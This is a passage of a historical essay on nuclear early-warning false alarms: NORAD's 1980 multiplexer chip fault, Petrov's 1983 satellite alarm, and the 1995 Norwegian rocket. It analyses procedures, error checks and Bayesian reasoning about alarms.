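Soviet officers had also long distrusted their equipment. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent the Strategic Rocket Forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. Only one of the roughly 30 command centres that received it obeyed, and the others recognised the order as a mistake. Podvig lists this general distrust among the factors that reduced the danger, as it did in these cases. The same distrust could also have led officers to ignore a genuine order.

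### The faulty chip

The alarms of June 1980 began at a later stage, after NORAD's computers had analysed the sensor data. A small computer called a multiplexer put the results into messages for the other command posts. It also prepared the filler messages, which had zeros for the number of missiles.

The multiplexer contained a 74175, a common 46-cent chip that stores four binary digits. When it malfunctioned, some of the zeros became twos. A single wrong binary digit can turn a 0 into a 2, because their usual computer codes end in 0000 and 0010. The twos appeared at random, in different parts of the message and on the lines to different command posts. Borning wrote that the system filled in random digits, but Hart and Goldwater specify twos, as does Defense Secretary Harold Brown's memorandum to President Carter, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980).

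Standard error checks existed for faults of this kind, but Borning found that NORAD used none of them on these messages. The simplest is a parity bit, an extra binary digit that the sending computer adds to each character to make the number of 1s even. A fault that turns the character 0 into a 2 changes one of these digits, so the number of 1s becomes odd and the receiving computer rejects the character. A cyclic redundancy check covers a whole message. The sender in effect treats the message as one long number, divides it by an agreed number and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division and checks that the remainder matches.

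NORAD added both checks after June. But a check can only detect errors introduced after the computer calculates it. If the multiplexer had inserted a two before calculating the remainder, the false message would have passed. NORAD therefore also wrote software that followed each message through its preparation and compared the output with the input.

The first false alarm came on 28 May, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody ordered an alert. The longer alarm on 3 June began at 2.26 a.m. Washington time. Brown's memorandum gives most of the times.

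| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two submarine-launched missiles, and the number soon jumps to 200 |
| Less than 2 | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 ICBMs |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, and the duty officer opens a missile display conference |
| Shortly afterwards | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 ICBMs, all of which have supposedly landed; the duty officer calls a threat assessment conference |
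| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

Borning writes that the alert ended after three minutes and 12 seconds, which is hard to reconcile with these times. Brown's figure of half an hour is better because he wrote from inside the department four days after the event.

SAC telephoned NORAD soon after the first false missiles appeared, and NORAD reported no sign of any. The data for NORAD's own screen bypassed the multiplexer, so the false missiles never appeared there. NORAD's answer was correct, but it had no display of the messages it was sending to the other posts, so its officers could not see the error they were being asked about.

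According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts had decided within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow any sequence expected in an attack, and the command posts were seeing different things. Brown added that the screens showed sensor data beside the computer's output, so duty officers could see from the beginning that the sensor data did not support the output. The report that 220 missiles had already landed would have been an even clearer sign of error to an officer in the undamaged Pentagon.

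In an earlier false alarm, on 21 June 1978, a radar in North Dakota triggered a threat assessment conference. Officers dismissed the alarm partly because the sensors had reported in the wrong order. In *Daily Report Item*, Odom (1978) told Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, that this radar was one of the last in the warning sequence, so an attack had been very unlikely from the start. NORAD found a computer error within seven minutes.

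### From false numbers to running engines

SAC's bomber crews responded on 3 June before anyone had determined what the numbers meant, because the duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers and tankers on any indication of attack. According to Borning, about a hundred B-52 crews started their engines. He and the press also reported that land-based missile crews went to a higher state of alert and that submarines received word of the alarm. No bomber taxied or took off. According to a 1980 background note at the National Security Archive, SAC sometimes alerted crews or started engines after ordinary detections that lasted long enough, so the engine starts were less alarming to the crews than later accounts suggest.

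The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But Pacific Command's procedures treated such a conference as a reason to prepare its airborne command post in Hawaii for take-off. NORAD's commander confirmed that there was no attack, but the aircraft took off anyway and stayed up for several hours. According to a NORAD chronology at the National Security Archive, Atlantic Command also wrongly reported signs of submarine missiles during the conference.

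The best-known story about these alarms probably dates from the same night. According to Robert Gates's memoir, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that about 250 Soviet missiles had been launched, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski believed that Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

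The Archive's 2012 account follows Gates in dating this to 9 November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. June fits better because the hour matches, the rising numbers resemble those on the June screens more than the 1,400 missiles of November, and Odom wrote of the June conference call, "I monitored the call last night – eerie". But Gates was retelling another man's story in a book published in 1996, and the details may have changed. If the story is accurate, a report of an all-out attack that no sensor supported came within a minute of reaching the president.

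After 3 June, engineers installed software to catch the error if it happened again. They also ran the system in the same configuration, hoping the fault would recur so they could find it. The fault recurred at 3.38 p.m. on 6 June. The new software failed to stop it, SAC's screen showed 2,000 ICBMs, and SAC crews started their engines again. NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the data, and SAC ended the alert after 17 minutes.

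GAO lists this June 1980 alarm as another threat assessment conference, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that officers kept the response below that level. Seven months after the November alarm, NORAD had again used the live warning network for a test, this time to find a fault it knew could alert the bombers. It switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software only after this alarm.

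A task force named the chip as the most likely cause, and an analysis by Ford Aerospace supported that finding, but it was not quite certain. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the chip fail again in tests, and Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside the statement. The fault on 6 June had helped the engineers trace the error to the multiplexer, but finding the failed part inside it was harder.

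### Shared faults and overlapping alarms

The November and June alarms misled several screens at once because the screens depended on shared equipment. A small calculation, for illustration only, shows how much a little sharing matters. Suppose that each of two warning channels gives a false report in one trial out of 1,000. If their faults are entirely independent, both err together with probability

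0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or once in a million trials. Now suppose that 5 per cent of each channel's faults come from something they share. The chance of a shared fault is 0.05 × 0.001, or 0.00005. The remaining faults are still independent and coincide with probability 0.00095 × 0.00095, or about 0.0000009. Together these come to about 0.000051, roughly one trial in 20,000 and some 50 times the figure for independent channels.

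About 98 per cent of the double errors in this example come from the shared 5 per cent. Making both channels twice as reliable would cut double errors to a quarter if the channels were independent, but only to about half here. Engineers can do better by finding the shared part, although it may be hard to see in advance, as with the multiplexer, which was a minor piece of communications equipment before June 1980.

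Independent false reports can also coincide because there are many of them. One widely reported count gives 20,784 false indications of missile attack from 1977 to 1984, of which a little over 5 per cent, or about 130 a year, needed a second look. Suppose, again for illustration, that these occurred at random and each took ten minutes to resolve. Officers would spend 1,300 of the year's 525,600 minutes on them, or about 0.25 per cent. Each of the 130 would then have about a 0.25 per cent chance of beginning while another was still open, which gives 0.32 overlaps a year, or about one every three years. The number of overlaps grows with the square of the number of indications, so twice as many indications would produce four times as many overlaps.

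The large number works out at about 2,600 a year, which nearly matches Hart and Goldwater's figures for missile display conferences, including routine ones. The total therefore looks like a count of conferences, many of which dealt with real launches, harmless heat sources or sensor adjustments. In her thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, the US Navy officer Marsh (1985) criticised researchers who had treated display conferences as false alarms and then predicted accidental war from their growing number. She attributed the increase to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet tests and new rules for calling conferences. By her definition, NORAD had six false alarms from 1978 to 1980.

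Most overlaps would also be harmless, because two ambiguous signals are dangerous together only if they appear to belong to the same attack, as the four reports of 1956 did. Sagan worried about a narrower case, a false alarm during a real Soviet missile test. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences on possible threats to North America in 18 months. At that rate, the chance of one beginning during a 32-minute alarm like that of 3 June is about 0.6 per cent, which is low but not negligible. This estimate assumes that the events are unrelated, but in a crisis they would be linked, because both sides would be moving and testing forces more often and more people would be looking for signs of an attack.

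### Alerts that feed on each other

An American alarm could also create its own supporting evidence. During an alarm, bomber crews start their engines, command aircraft take off and radio traffic increases. If Soviet intelligence notices, Soviet commanders may raise their forces' readiness as a precaution. American sensors then detect Soviet activity that was absent when the alarm began, and officers who had doubted the first warning have a reason to believe it. Any further precautions they take give Soviet intelligence more activity to observe.

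Whether a cycle of mutual alerts settles down depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Suppose that a false alarm raises American readiness by one step, that the Soviet Union answers with a fraction *r* of a step, and that each later response is the same fraction of the one before it. The total is 1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + ..., which equals 1/(1 − *r*) if *r* is less than 1. The original step grows to 1.25 steps if *r* is 0.2 and to 5 steps if *r* is 0.8. If *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. These values are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. In this model, Borning's claim that the two countries' forces become more tightly coupled as tension rises means that *r* increases with tension.

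Some theorists went further and treated the coupling as automatic. In Bereanu's model, as Marsh describes it, an American false alarm triggers the American launch system, which triggers the Soviet warning system, which triggers the Soviet launch system. Marsh objected that the model leaves out the people who assess the warning and decide what to do. The events of 1980 support her objection for missile launches, but less well for precautions, because SAC's duty officer had to start the engines on any indication, and Pacific Command's aircraft took off after NORAD had already dismissed the threat.

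There is no sign that the false alarms set off an escalating series of alerts in either year. Pentagon officials said they had seen no rise in Soviet readiness after the alarm of 3 June. They were less confident about future false alarms. When reporters asked about such an escalation, Assistant Secretary of Defense Thomas Ross answered, "I'm going to duck that question". Another official said he hoped the Soviet Union had a system as secure as the American one.

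The Soviet leadership may have learned of the November 1979 alarm from American newspapers. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter on 14 November, a few days after the first reports, and called the incident "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially troubled by reports that the warning had not reached top American leaders. Such reports would worry a government that saw another country's forces go on alert, because they suggest that nobody senior is in control of those forces.

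The United States did not reply until 4 December, when it called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that its forces were under reliable control. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the wording gratuitously insulting. He also told his superiors that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. A frank explanation might have given Moscow some reason to discount the next American alert. Moscow replied that its concern had been "profound and natural" and that the American answer was not satisfactory.

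### Whether the repairs removed the danger

After June 1980, NORAD changed the filler messages so that they no longer resembled attack reports, added a display of everything it sent out, and required its commander to release outgoing warnings. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data, under most conditions, with data received directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. Contractors and Air Force engineers inspected more than 400 circuits and corrected wiring errors. These repairs were sensible, and some addressed more than the failed chip. SAC's new rule, for example, would help against any false number introduced at NORAD, whatever the cause.

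Sagan thought such repairs did not address the underlying problem. According to the Archive's summary, he argued that the false warnings were symptoms of more serious faults in the design of the command system, and that officials preferred to blame a 46-cent chip or a person with the wrong tape. Like Perrow, he expected complex, tightly coupled systems to keep producing accidents, and he doubted that military organisations would learn enough from the ones they survived. He also warned that the same alarms could have had worse results in a crisis, when nervous officers might have launched the bombers or gone further.

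The rival school, high-reliability theory, grew out of studies of aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity supply by Todd La Porte and colleagues at Berkeley. They found organisations that ran hazardous equipment with very few serious accidents. The leaders of these organisations put safety first, provided backups for important people and machines, trained operators constantly, gave them authority to act, and learned from small failures. A defender of this view can argue that NORAD's staff acted as such an organisation should. They checked with one another, noticed that the sensors showed nothing, recognised each warning as false and then improved the equipment. Hart and Goldwater made a similar argument when they wrote that, in a real sense, the total system had worked properly.

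This description fits the minutes during the alarms better than the years before them. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer but did not get one until after simulated missiles had appeared on live screens. GAO traced the delays in the 427M system to eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices, only one of which was at NORAD. NORAD had to postpone 49 warning requirements because the standard computers lacked the capacity for them. Hart and Goldwater found that the management of missile warning was split among four commands, but they saw no evidence that this had contributed to the June alarms. In March 1980 Hartinger assured the Air Force that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repeat of the November alarm. They may have done so, but the next alarms began less than three months later in a different part of the system.

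Later audits are also mixed. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of testimony to Congress in September 1985, reported that NORAD had addressed the problems behind the earlier false events but that such events had not stopped. The central command post still lacked an uninterruptible power supply, a need GAO had reported since before the June alarms. In 1986, according to The IT Law Wiki's summary of another GAO report, NORAD and the three other command centres still did not process and display warning data identically. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) found that no phase of five modernisation programmes was in operation after almost eight years.

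But Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 without leading to alert measures. If he was right, the repairs and new procedures had some of the effect NORAD wanted, because false data no longer led crews to start their engines. The continued failures support Sagan's claim that the danger remained, but the lack of alert measures weakens any suggestion that NORAD had learned nothing. Sagan and his opponents disagree partly because he treats an alarm that almost got out of hand as evidence of danger, while they can treat the same alarm as evidence that the safeguards worked.

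The record is too short to show statistically how likely a false alarm was to lead to a launch. None of Marsh's six false alarms did, but if the chance were the same each time, that result would still be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with any chance up to 39 per cent per alarm. Nobody thinks the chance was anywhere near that high, but that judgement comes from knowledge of the procedures, not from the six outcomes.

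On the evidence, Borning was right that the United States was "nowhere near" launching its missiles in November 1979 or June 1980. He argued that people had time to notice that a computer was malfunctioning, and that the rules called for confirmation by an independent system. The sensors never showed any missiles, no missile attack conference took place, and Carter did not have to make a decision. GAO told Congress in 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". That can also be true, since a premature reaction might be a bomber taking off or a command aircraft leaving Hawaii, and commanders can call both back.

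He was confident only about times of relative calm, and noted that, as far as the public knew, neither country had tested its command system with both sides on high alert. Marsh judged accidental war not very probable if the United States waited for stronger confirmation of an attack, and significantly more likely if it adopted launch on warning. In June 1980 the officers disbelieved the alarm within minutes but needed about half an hour, roughly the flight time of an ICBM, to close it.

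## The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995

The usual accounts of the two best-known Soviet and Russian alarms rest on a doubtful assumption, that Moscow was ready to launch on warning. They describe both alarms as coming much closer to war than the American ones of 1979 and 1980. In the first account, a Soviet lieutenant colonel prevented a nuclear war in September 1983 by judging his computer's warning to be false. In the second, President Boris Yeltsin had a few minutes in January 1995 to decide whether to launch nuclear missiles in response to a Norwegian research rocket.

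### From alarm to launch order

Podvig reconstructs the Soviet procedure from memoirs, interviews and a 2003 book by Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel of the Strategic Rocket Forces. In peacetime the command equipment physically cannot carry out a launch order. Only the country's leaders can change this, by issuing the preliminary command, which allows launch orders to be transmitted but does not order a launch.

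| Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | The early-warning system and its crews | The system signals a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch |
| Validation | Command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff | Officers judge whether the alarm is genuine, though some alarms may travel up the chain before anyone has judged them |
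| Conference call | The General Secretary (later the president), the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff | They discuss the warning over a dedicated network called Kavkaz |
| Preliminary command | The same leaders, using portable terminals called Cheget | Launch orders can now reach the forces |
| Wait | The General Staff | Officers look for nuclear detonations on the country's territory |
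| Launch order | The leaders | The missiles fire, unless the leaders decide not to retaliate |

The preliminary command did not launch any missiles, so the threshold for issuing it was not prohibitively high. It also prepared backup command routes, including the Perimeter system of command missiles, in case an attack killed the leadership. Even after a detonation, the leaders could still choose not to launch. According to an interview Podvig conducted in 2002, they might have treated a single missile or a single explosion as an accident.

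The Soviet Union settled on this approach after a dispute in the late 1960s between rival missile design bureaus, known as the "small civil war". Planners rejected launch on warning and chose to absorb an attack in hardened silos, then retaliate. This was realistic because American missiles of the 1970s were too inaccurate to destroy most of the silos. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Commanders have less reason to launch before the first warhead lands if they expect enough of their weapons to survive.

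Geography also favoured waiting. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) estimates that Soviet radars might give the leaders 15 minutes' warning, and says that Moscow built its warning satellites to extend this to perhaps 30. In a later paper, Podvig argues that the satellites could confirm an attack but could not add time for the decision. These claims are easier to reconcile if the leaders wanted the satellites and radars to agree. A satellite might detect the launch early, but the leaders would still have to wait for the radars, and the Soviet Union had none in forward positions like the American one in Greenland.

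In the early 1980s the Soviet forces began preparing to launch from under attack. The leaders would still have waited for the first detonations, but would have retaliated before the last. Engineers hardened the silos so that a missile could launch even after a warhead had hit the silo next to it.

However, only procedure required that wait, whereas a physical barrier prevented a launch until the preliminary command was issued. Podvig accepts that the system technically allowed a launch on sensor data alone. A preliminary command issued on a false alarm would therefore not have launched any missiles, but it would have removed the strongest safeguard against launching them.

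Evidence from the failed coup of August 1991 conflicts on who had to agree to a Soviet nuclear launch. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) translates testimony from the officers who looked after President Mikhail Gorbachev's terminal when the plotters cut his communications. Their commander in Moscow, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, told prosecutors that the strategic forces could not be commanded without the president's terminal. But Yuri Maslyukov, who headed the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission, said that the General Staff could launch a retaliatory strike without the president. The two men may have been describing different arrangements, one for normal use and another for a war in which the president was dead.

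The mistaken alert order of the mid-1970s, which only one of about thirty command centres obeyed, was much further from a launch. It only told the forces to raise their readiness, as the high command might do in a crisis. Yarynich's book calls this order a "preliminary command", but Podvig uses the term differently, and anyone who confuses the two senses would think the forces had come much closer to firing.

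The order had little effect because it depended on officers to carry it out. Officers at the missile bases might have found a mistaken preliminary command harder to stop, because it acts on the communications equipment itself.

### Sunlight in the satellites

The Soviet military formally accepted its first warning satellites, called Oko ("eye"), in December 1982, and seven were working in September 1983. American satellites look down on the whole face of the Earth, so they must distinguish a rocket's heat from sunlight reflected by clouds and snow. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains how the Soviet designers tried to avoid this problem by watching the Earth's edge. Once a missile has climbed five or ten miles, it stands out against black space. Sunlight reflected from clouds near the edge must cross a long stretch of atmosphere to reach the satellite, and the air absorbs much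 of it.

The satellites got this view by following elongated orbits that passed close to the Earth in the south and very high above it in the north. They took turns watching the American missile fields from far above northern Europe.

Shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was on watch, almost 32,000 km up. Forden and colleagues calculated that a line from the satellite to Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American ICBM field, would have continued towards the sun. They suggest that high clouds over Malmstrom acted as mirrors. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction, so little of it reaches any one observer. At the right angle, however, they can reflect far more of it one way, as a lake does near sunset. High clouds also have less air above them to absorb the light. As different clouds began to reflect the sun, the computer registered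 one launch, then four more.

The role of the clouds is conjecture, but it is consistent with the findings of an official commission, which reportedly concluded that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting conditions. On this account, sunlight produced the signal and the program misclassified it as burning rocket motors.

The crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. If the explanation is right, every part was working as designed. The designers had chosen the glancing view to keep out reflected sunlight, but around the autumn equinox that view lined up the satellite, the missile field and the sun. This was a hidden interaction between the orbit, the season, the clouds and the computer program. As with the moon over Thule in 1960, checking for broken parts could not reveal a natural cause that the program had failed to recognise.

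In 1984 the Soviet Union apparently assigned a satellite over the eastern Atlantic to watch the same missile fields from a second angle. This dealt with this particular fault, because the sun could not reflect strongly towards both satellites at once. However, the second satellite also used an infrared sensor, so its confirmation was not strictly independent.

### What Petrov could check

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the control centre at Serpukhov-15, south of Moscow. According to Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, he was standing in for a sick colleague and had spent several weeks debugging the main computer.

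The political situation gave him reasons to believe an alarm. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. Radar controllers had been tracking an American reconnaissance aircraft, lost it when its path crossed the airliner's, and began tracking the airliner instead. The United States was preparing to station new missiles in Europe, and Soviet intelligence had been looking for signs of an American first strike since 1981.

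Petrov also had reasons for doubt. Operators at the centre could see the picture from the satellite's sensors as well as the computer's assessment. Podvig reports that this visual check did not confirm the launches, while Chatham House says that poor weather made it impossible. The difference matters because a picture without missiles is evidence against an attack only if the view is clear. Podvig's version is more convincing, since the picture came from the satellite itself.

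Chatham House also reports that readings from other Oko satellites matched those from the first. Podvig does not mention this, and it is hard to reconcile with the reflection theory, which depends on one satellite being in a particular position.

The console gave the warning a reliability rating of 3, the highest. Petrov thought this suspicious, because the system should not have been able to reach that level in such conditions. He also doubted that the United States would attack without warning, and he knew that the new satellites were unreliable. He expected a real attack to be massive, and later said, "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles."

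He told the command post of the early-warning army that the alarm was false. He later recalled thinking the odds were 50/50.

Bruce Blair, who met Petrov, thought that Petrov's training had not conditioned him to accept a computer's assessment as final. The system's designers, by contrast, took particular pride in having computers assess the signals instead of people, according to Podvig's website, the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022). Petrov's knowledge of the machine's faults protected him from automation bias, but an officer who knew less about its software might have believed the alarm because of the high reliability rating.

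### Whether he prevented a war

NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* credits Petrov with possibly preventing an all-out nuclear war, and Chatham House says the false alarm "could very easily have resulted in retaliation". Retaliation would have required Petrov's superiors to believe the alarm and Soviet leaders to act on it, abandoning their rule of waiting for detonations. Chatham House mentions the belief that the Soviet Union would not have launched on warning, but does not take it into account in its conclusion about retaliation.

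Accounts differ about what Petrov could have stopped. According to Forden, Petrov refused to pass the alert to his superiors. Podvig thinks the alarm had probably passed automatically up the whole chain to the General Staff before Petrov gave his assessment. Petrov's recollections give this some support, because they suggest that the General Staff was calling him for more information.

If so, officers at three higher levels could also assess the alarm. Such alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, so a flashing warning would not have been new there. In 1978 a false alarm produced by training data had also reached the General Staff before the army command centre cancelled it. If Petrov had said nothing in 1983, the radars would still have detected no missiles. Podvig concludes that others would probably have recognised the error, and that the most drastic response open to the leadership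 was the preliminary command.

Podvig's case is strong on procedure but weaker on what people did that night. No General Staff record has come to light, so the lack of any sign that it considered acting is only limited evidence that it did not. Podvig acknowledges that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had kept silent or confirmed the alarm. In 2000 he and two co-authors called the incident "all but disastrous", but they thought the launch arrangements were unclear at the time. By 2025, with a fuller account of the procedure, he judged the danger "somewhat exaggerated". The later judgement is better because, although Petrov's report made a serious mistake less likely, several other things would have had to go wrong before a missile was launched.

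The Soviet military treated the alarm as unusually serious. The commission reported to the defence minister, who had a "stern conversation" with the system's chief designer, according to one semi-official history. Petrov believed the investigators had tried to blame him for the failure. He said in 2004 that honouring him would have meant blaming somebody else, above all the system's developers. The public learned of the alarm only in the 1990s, through the memoirs of a retired general, Yuri Votintsev.

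### How much an alarm should count

Bayes' rule, which calculates how far new evidence should change a belief, offers a way to test whether Petrov's disbelief was reasonable. Let *a* be the chance of an attack on a given night, *d* the chance that the system detects a real attack, and *f* the chance that it raises a false alarm on a night without one. The chance that an alarm is true is then

(*d* × *a*) / (*d* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)).

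Suppose that the system detects 99 per cent of attacks, that an attack comes on one night in 100,000, and that a false alarm comes on one night in 100. These numbers are assumptions, since nobody has published real ones. The probability that an alarm is real is the probability of a detected attack (0.99 × 0.00001, or 0.0000099) divided by the probability of any alarm (about 0.01). That is about 0.001, or 0.1 per cent. An officer who knew only that the system was "99 per cent reliable" at detecting attacks could overestimate the chance that an alarm was real by a factor of about a thousand.

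| Situation | Chance of attack that night | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary night, poor machine | 1 in 100,000 | 1 night in 100 | 0.1 per cent |
| Crisis, poor machine | 1 in 1,000 | 1 night in 100 | 9 per cent |
| Ordinary night, better machine | 1 in 100,000 | 1 night in 10,000 | 9 per cent |
| Crisis, better machine | 1 in 1,000 | 1 night in 10,000 | 91 per cent |

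A crisis that makes an attack a hundred times more likely raises the probability that an alarm is real by almost as much as cutting the system's false alarms to a hundredth. If both happened, an officer who dismissed every alarm, as Petrov dismissed his, would usually be wrong.

Petrov's missile count is separate evidence. Suppose that only one real attack in 100 would appear as five missiles or fewer, while half of all false alarms would. A count that small is then 50 times more likely in a false alarm than in a real attack, so it divides the odds of a real attack by 50. In a crisis with the poor machine, the chance that the alarm is true falls from 9 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. With the better machine, it falls from 91 per cent to about 17 per cent, still far too high to ignore.

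The strength of this argument depends on what the officer believes about the enemy's plans. Soviet leaders feared an attack aimed at killing them before they could respond, and such an attack might begin with a few missiles. If half of all real attacks began with five or fewer missiles, Petrov could infer nothing from the count, and the 91 per cent would stand. Even a massive attack begins with a first missile, so a count of five is more reassuring if it is still five several minutes later.

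The number of apparent launches could also have misled Petrov. Forden points out that if the reflections had produced hundreds of them, the same reasoning would have supported the alarm. The five launches were not separate confirmations, because the same sensor and program had produced them all from reflected sunlight.

If there was one false alarm per 100 nights, Petrov's 50/50 estimate implies, by the formula, that the chance of an attack that night was about one in 100 before the alarm sounded. This leaves out the small number of missiles reported and the lack of visual confirmation, both of which should have lowered the odds that the alarm was real. Even at 50/50, the Soviet procedure gave him a reason to call the alarm false. If he was wrong, the leaders would lose time to prepare, but the plan assumed that their forces would survive to retaliate. Wrongly confirming the alarm might have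 led to a preliminary command.

Soviet officers might have judged the same evidence differently six weeks later. From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, which used unfamiliar message formats and long radio silences. Chatham House reports that Soviet intelligence asked its officers in Western Europe to look for signs of a first strike, and that Soviet air units in Eastern Europe raised their readiness. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders expected an attack. The September reflections were unlikely to recur because the equinox had passed, but a false alarm from another cause would have reached officers who had more reason to believe it.

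### The rocket from Andøya

Relations between Moscow and Washington were far better by 25 January 1995, when Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the northern lights. The four-stage Black Brant XII climbed to about 1,500 km. Its path towards the North Pole took it through the view of a Russian early-warning radar near Olenegorsk, on the Kola peninsula.

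The site had launched more than 600 rockets before, but none as large as this one. To the radar crew, its flight resembled that of a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. By Petrov's reasoning, a lone Trident would be a strange way to begin a nuclear war, but Russian planners had studied one way it might happen. A single warhead exploding high in the atmosphere could blind the radars and hide a larger attack behind it, so a count of one missile was less reassuring in 1995 than a count of five had been in 1983.

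Norway had notified the embassies in Oslo five weeks earlier, in a foreign ministry letter of 21 December 1994 that the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2005) reproduces. The letter announced three rockets, including a four-stage Black Brant XII, for launch between five in the morning and noon on any day from 15 January to 10 February. It also gave the areas where the stages would fall, as a warning to ships. The last stage was due to fall less than 500 km from the North Pole, so anyone who plotted the coordinates could have seen that the rocket was not aimed at Russia.

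The letter asked the embassies to inform their national authorities and said no reply was necessary. The information had to go from an embassy to Moscow and from the diplomats to the military to reach Olenegorsk, and Norway had no way of knowing whether it arrived. The launch also fell outside the 1988 agreement under which Washington and Moscow notified each other of ballistic missile launches.

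Most accounts say that the notice got lost on the way, and Podvig thinks the radar operators most likely never received it. He has also suggested that somebody may have registered the notice without realizing how large this rocket would be. In that case the many earlier launches would have contributed to the mistake by leading the operators to expect another small rocket. Both explanations fit the known facts, but the first calls for a better route to the radar crews and the second for a notice that explains what they will see.

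In 1962 the radar crew at Moorestown had also mistaken a harmless object for a missile after a routine message failed to arrive. Neither radar malfunctioned. The 1995 radar detected a real rocket, but its operators lacked the information that would have explained it.

Norway later changed its notification procedures. The Jamestown Foundation's *Norwegian Missile Launch a "Routine" Event This Time* (1999) reported that when Norway launched a similar rocket in January 1999, a spokesman for the Russian missile forces announced that the warning system had detected it and confirmed that it posed no threat. How much of the improvement came from the new procedures and how much from the memory of 1995 is unclear.

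### The president's briefcase

The first public alarm in 1995 came from the news agency Interfax, which reported that Russian forces had shot down a combat missile, although Russia had no missile defences in the region. The story briefly unsettled currency markets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Missile Attack' on Russia Was Just a Science Probe* (1995). Interfax withdrew the story after about an hour. The Moscow Times' *False Report Of Missile Attack Sets Off Alarm* reported that the agency's deputy director blamed false information from a senior military source.

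On 26 January Yeltsin said that he had used his "black suitcase" for the first time the day before, to speak to the defence minister and generals and to follow the rocket's path. The Moscow Times noted at the time that it was unclear whether this suitcase was the portable nuclear command system.

If it was, the device was a Cheget terminal. It connects the president to Kavkaz, the network for the leaders' conference call, and lets him authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Popular accounts misleadingly call it a nuclear button, but it cannot launch a missile by itself, and officers at the command posts would still have to act.

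Later accounts of the 1995 alarm were more dramatic. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* describes radar operators alerting a duty general, who decided to send the alert to the highest levels. Blair told PBS that the alarm brought Yeltsin into an emergency conference with his nuclear advisers. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects the competing versions. Peter Vincent Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. The arms-control advocate Joseph Cirincione wrote that Yeltsin's senior officers were believed to have told him he had to launch. A US European Command history page includes the line "Russia almost launches a nuclear attack".

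Russian accounts in the same collection are mostly calmer, though some later ones also describe a risk of nuclear war. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, wrote in 1997 that the system had activated Yeltsin's briefcase automatically. By his account, officers resolved the matter in minutes and the alert reportedly never reached the crews at the missile bases. Officers at the warning station told Izvestia that they had quickly seen the rocket heading towards Spitsbergen, and that it required no extraordinary action.

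Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin. He reports that no knowledgeable source without an interest in the story has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals on 25 January, and that officers may instead have demonstrated one to the president the next day. His source for the demonstration is a 2014 letter from Blair, who had earlier told PBS that the briefcase was activated during the alarm. There was little time for a demonstration, because Yeltsin described the episode to Interfax on the 26th, at the start of a trip to Lipetsk. It could have taken place that morning, but he would then have had to describe it as something he had done the day before.

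Several people had reasons to make the alarm sound important. The war in Chechnya had damaged the Russian army's reputation, and Kommersant suggested at the time that Yeltsin wanted to remind the West of his nuclear weapons. Izvestia later reported that the officers in charge of missile warning were resisting a transfer to the Strategic Missile Forces and saw the alarm as a chance to show their worth. Tsypkin adds that control of the briefcase had become a symbol of political authority since the 1991 coup. These motives make Yeltsin's own statement weak evidence for the story, though they do not prove that he invented it.

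The dispute over the terminal also matters less than it seems, because even if the leaders did hold a conference call on 25 January, the most they could have done under the standard procedure was issue the preliminary command, and there is no account of them doing so. Forden wrote that Russia was "poised, for a few moments at least" to launch a full-scale attack, but he also argued that Yeltsin's display must have shown no massive attack. Russian satellites were watching the American missile fields around the clock and detected no launches. This did not rule out a larger attack from submarines, but the radar soon showed that the one rocket in flight was moving away. In 2020, Podvig rated the danger 3 out of 10.

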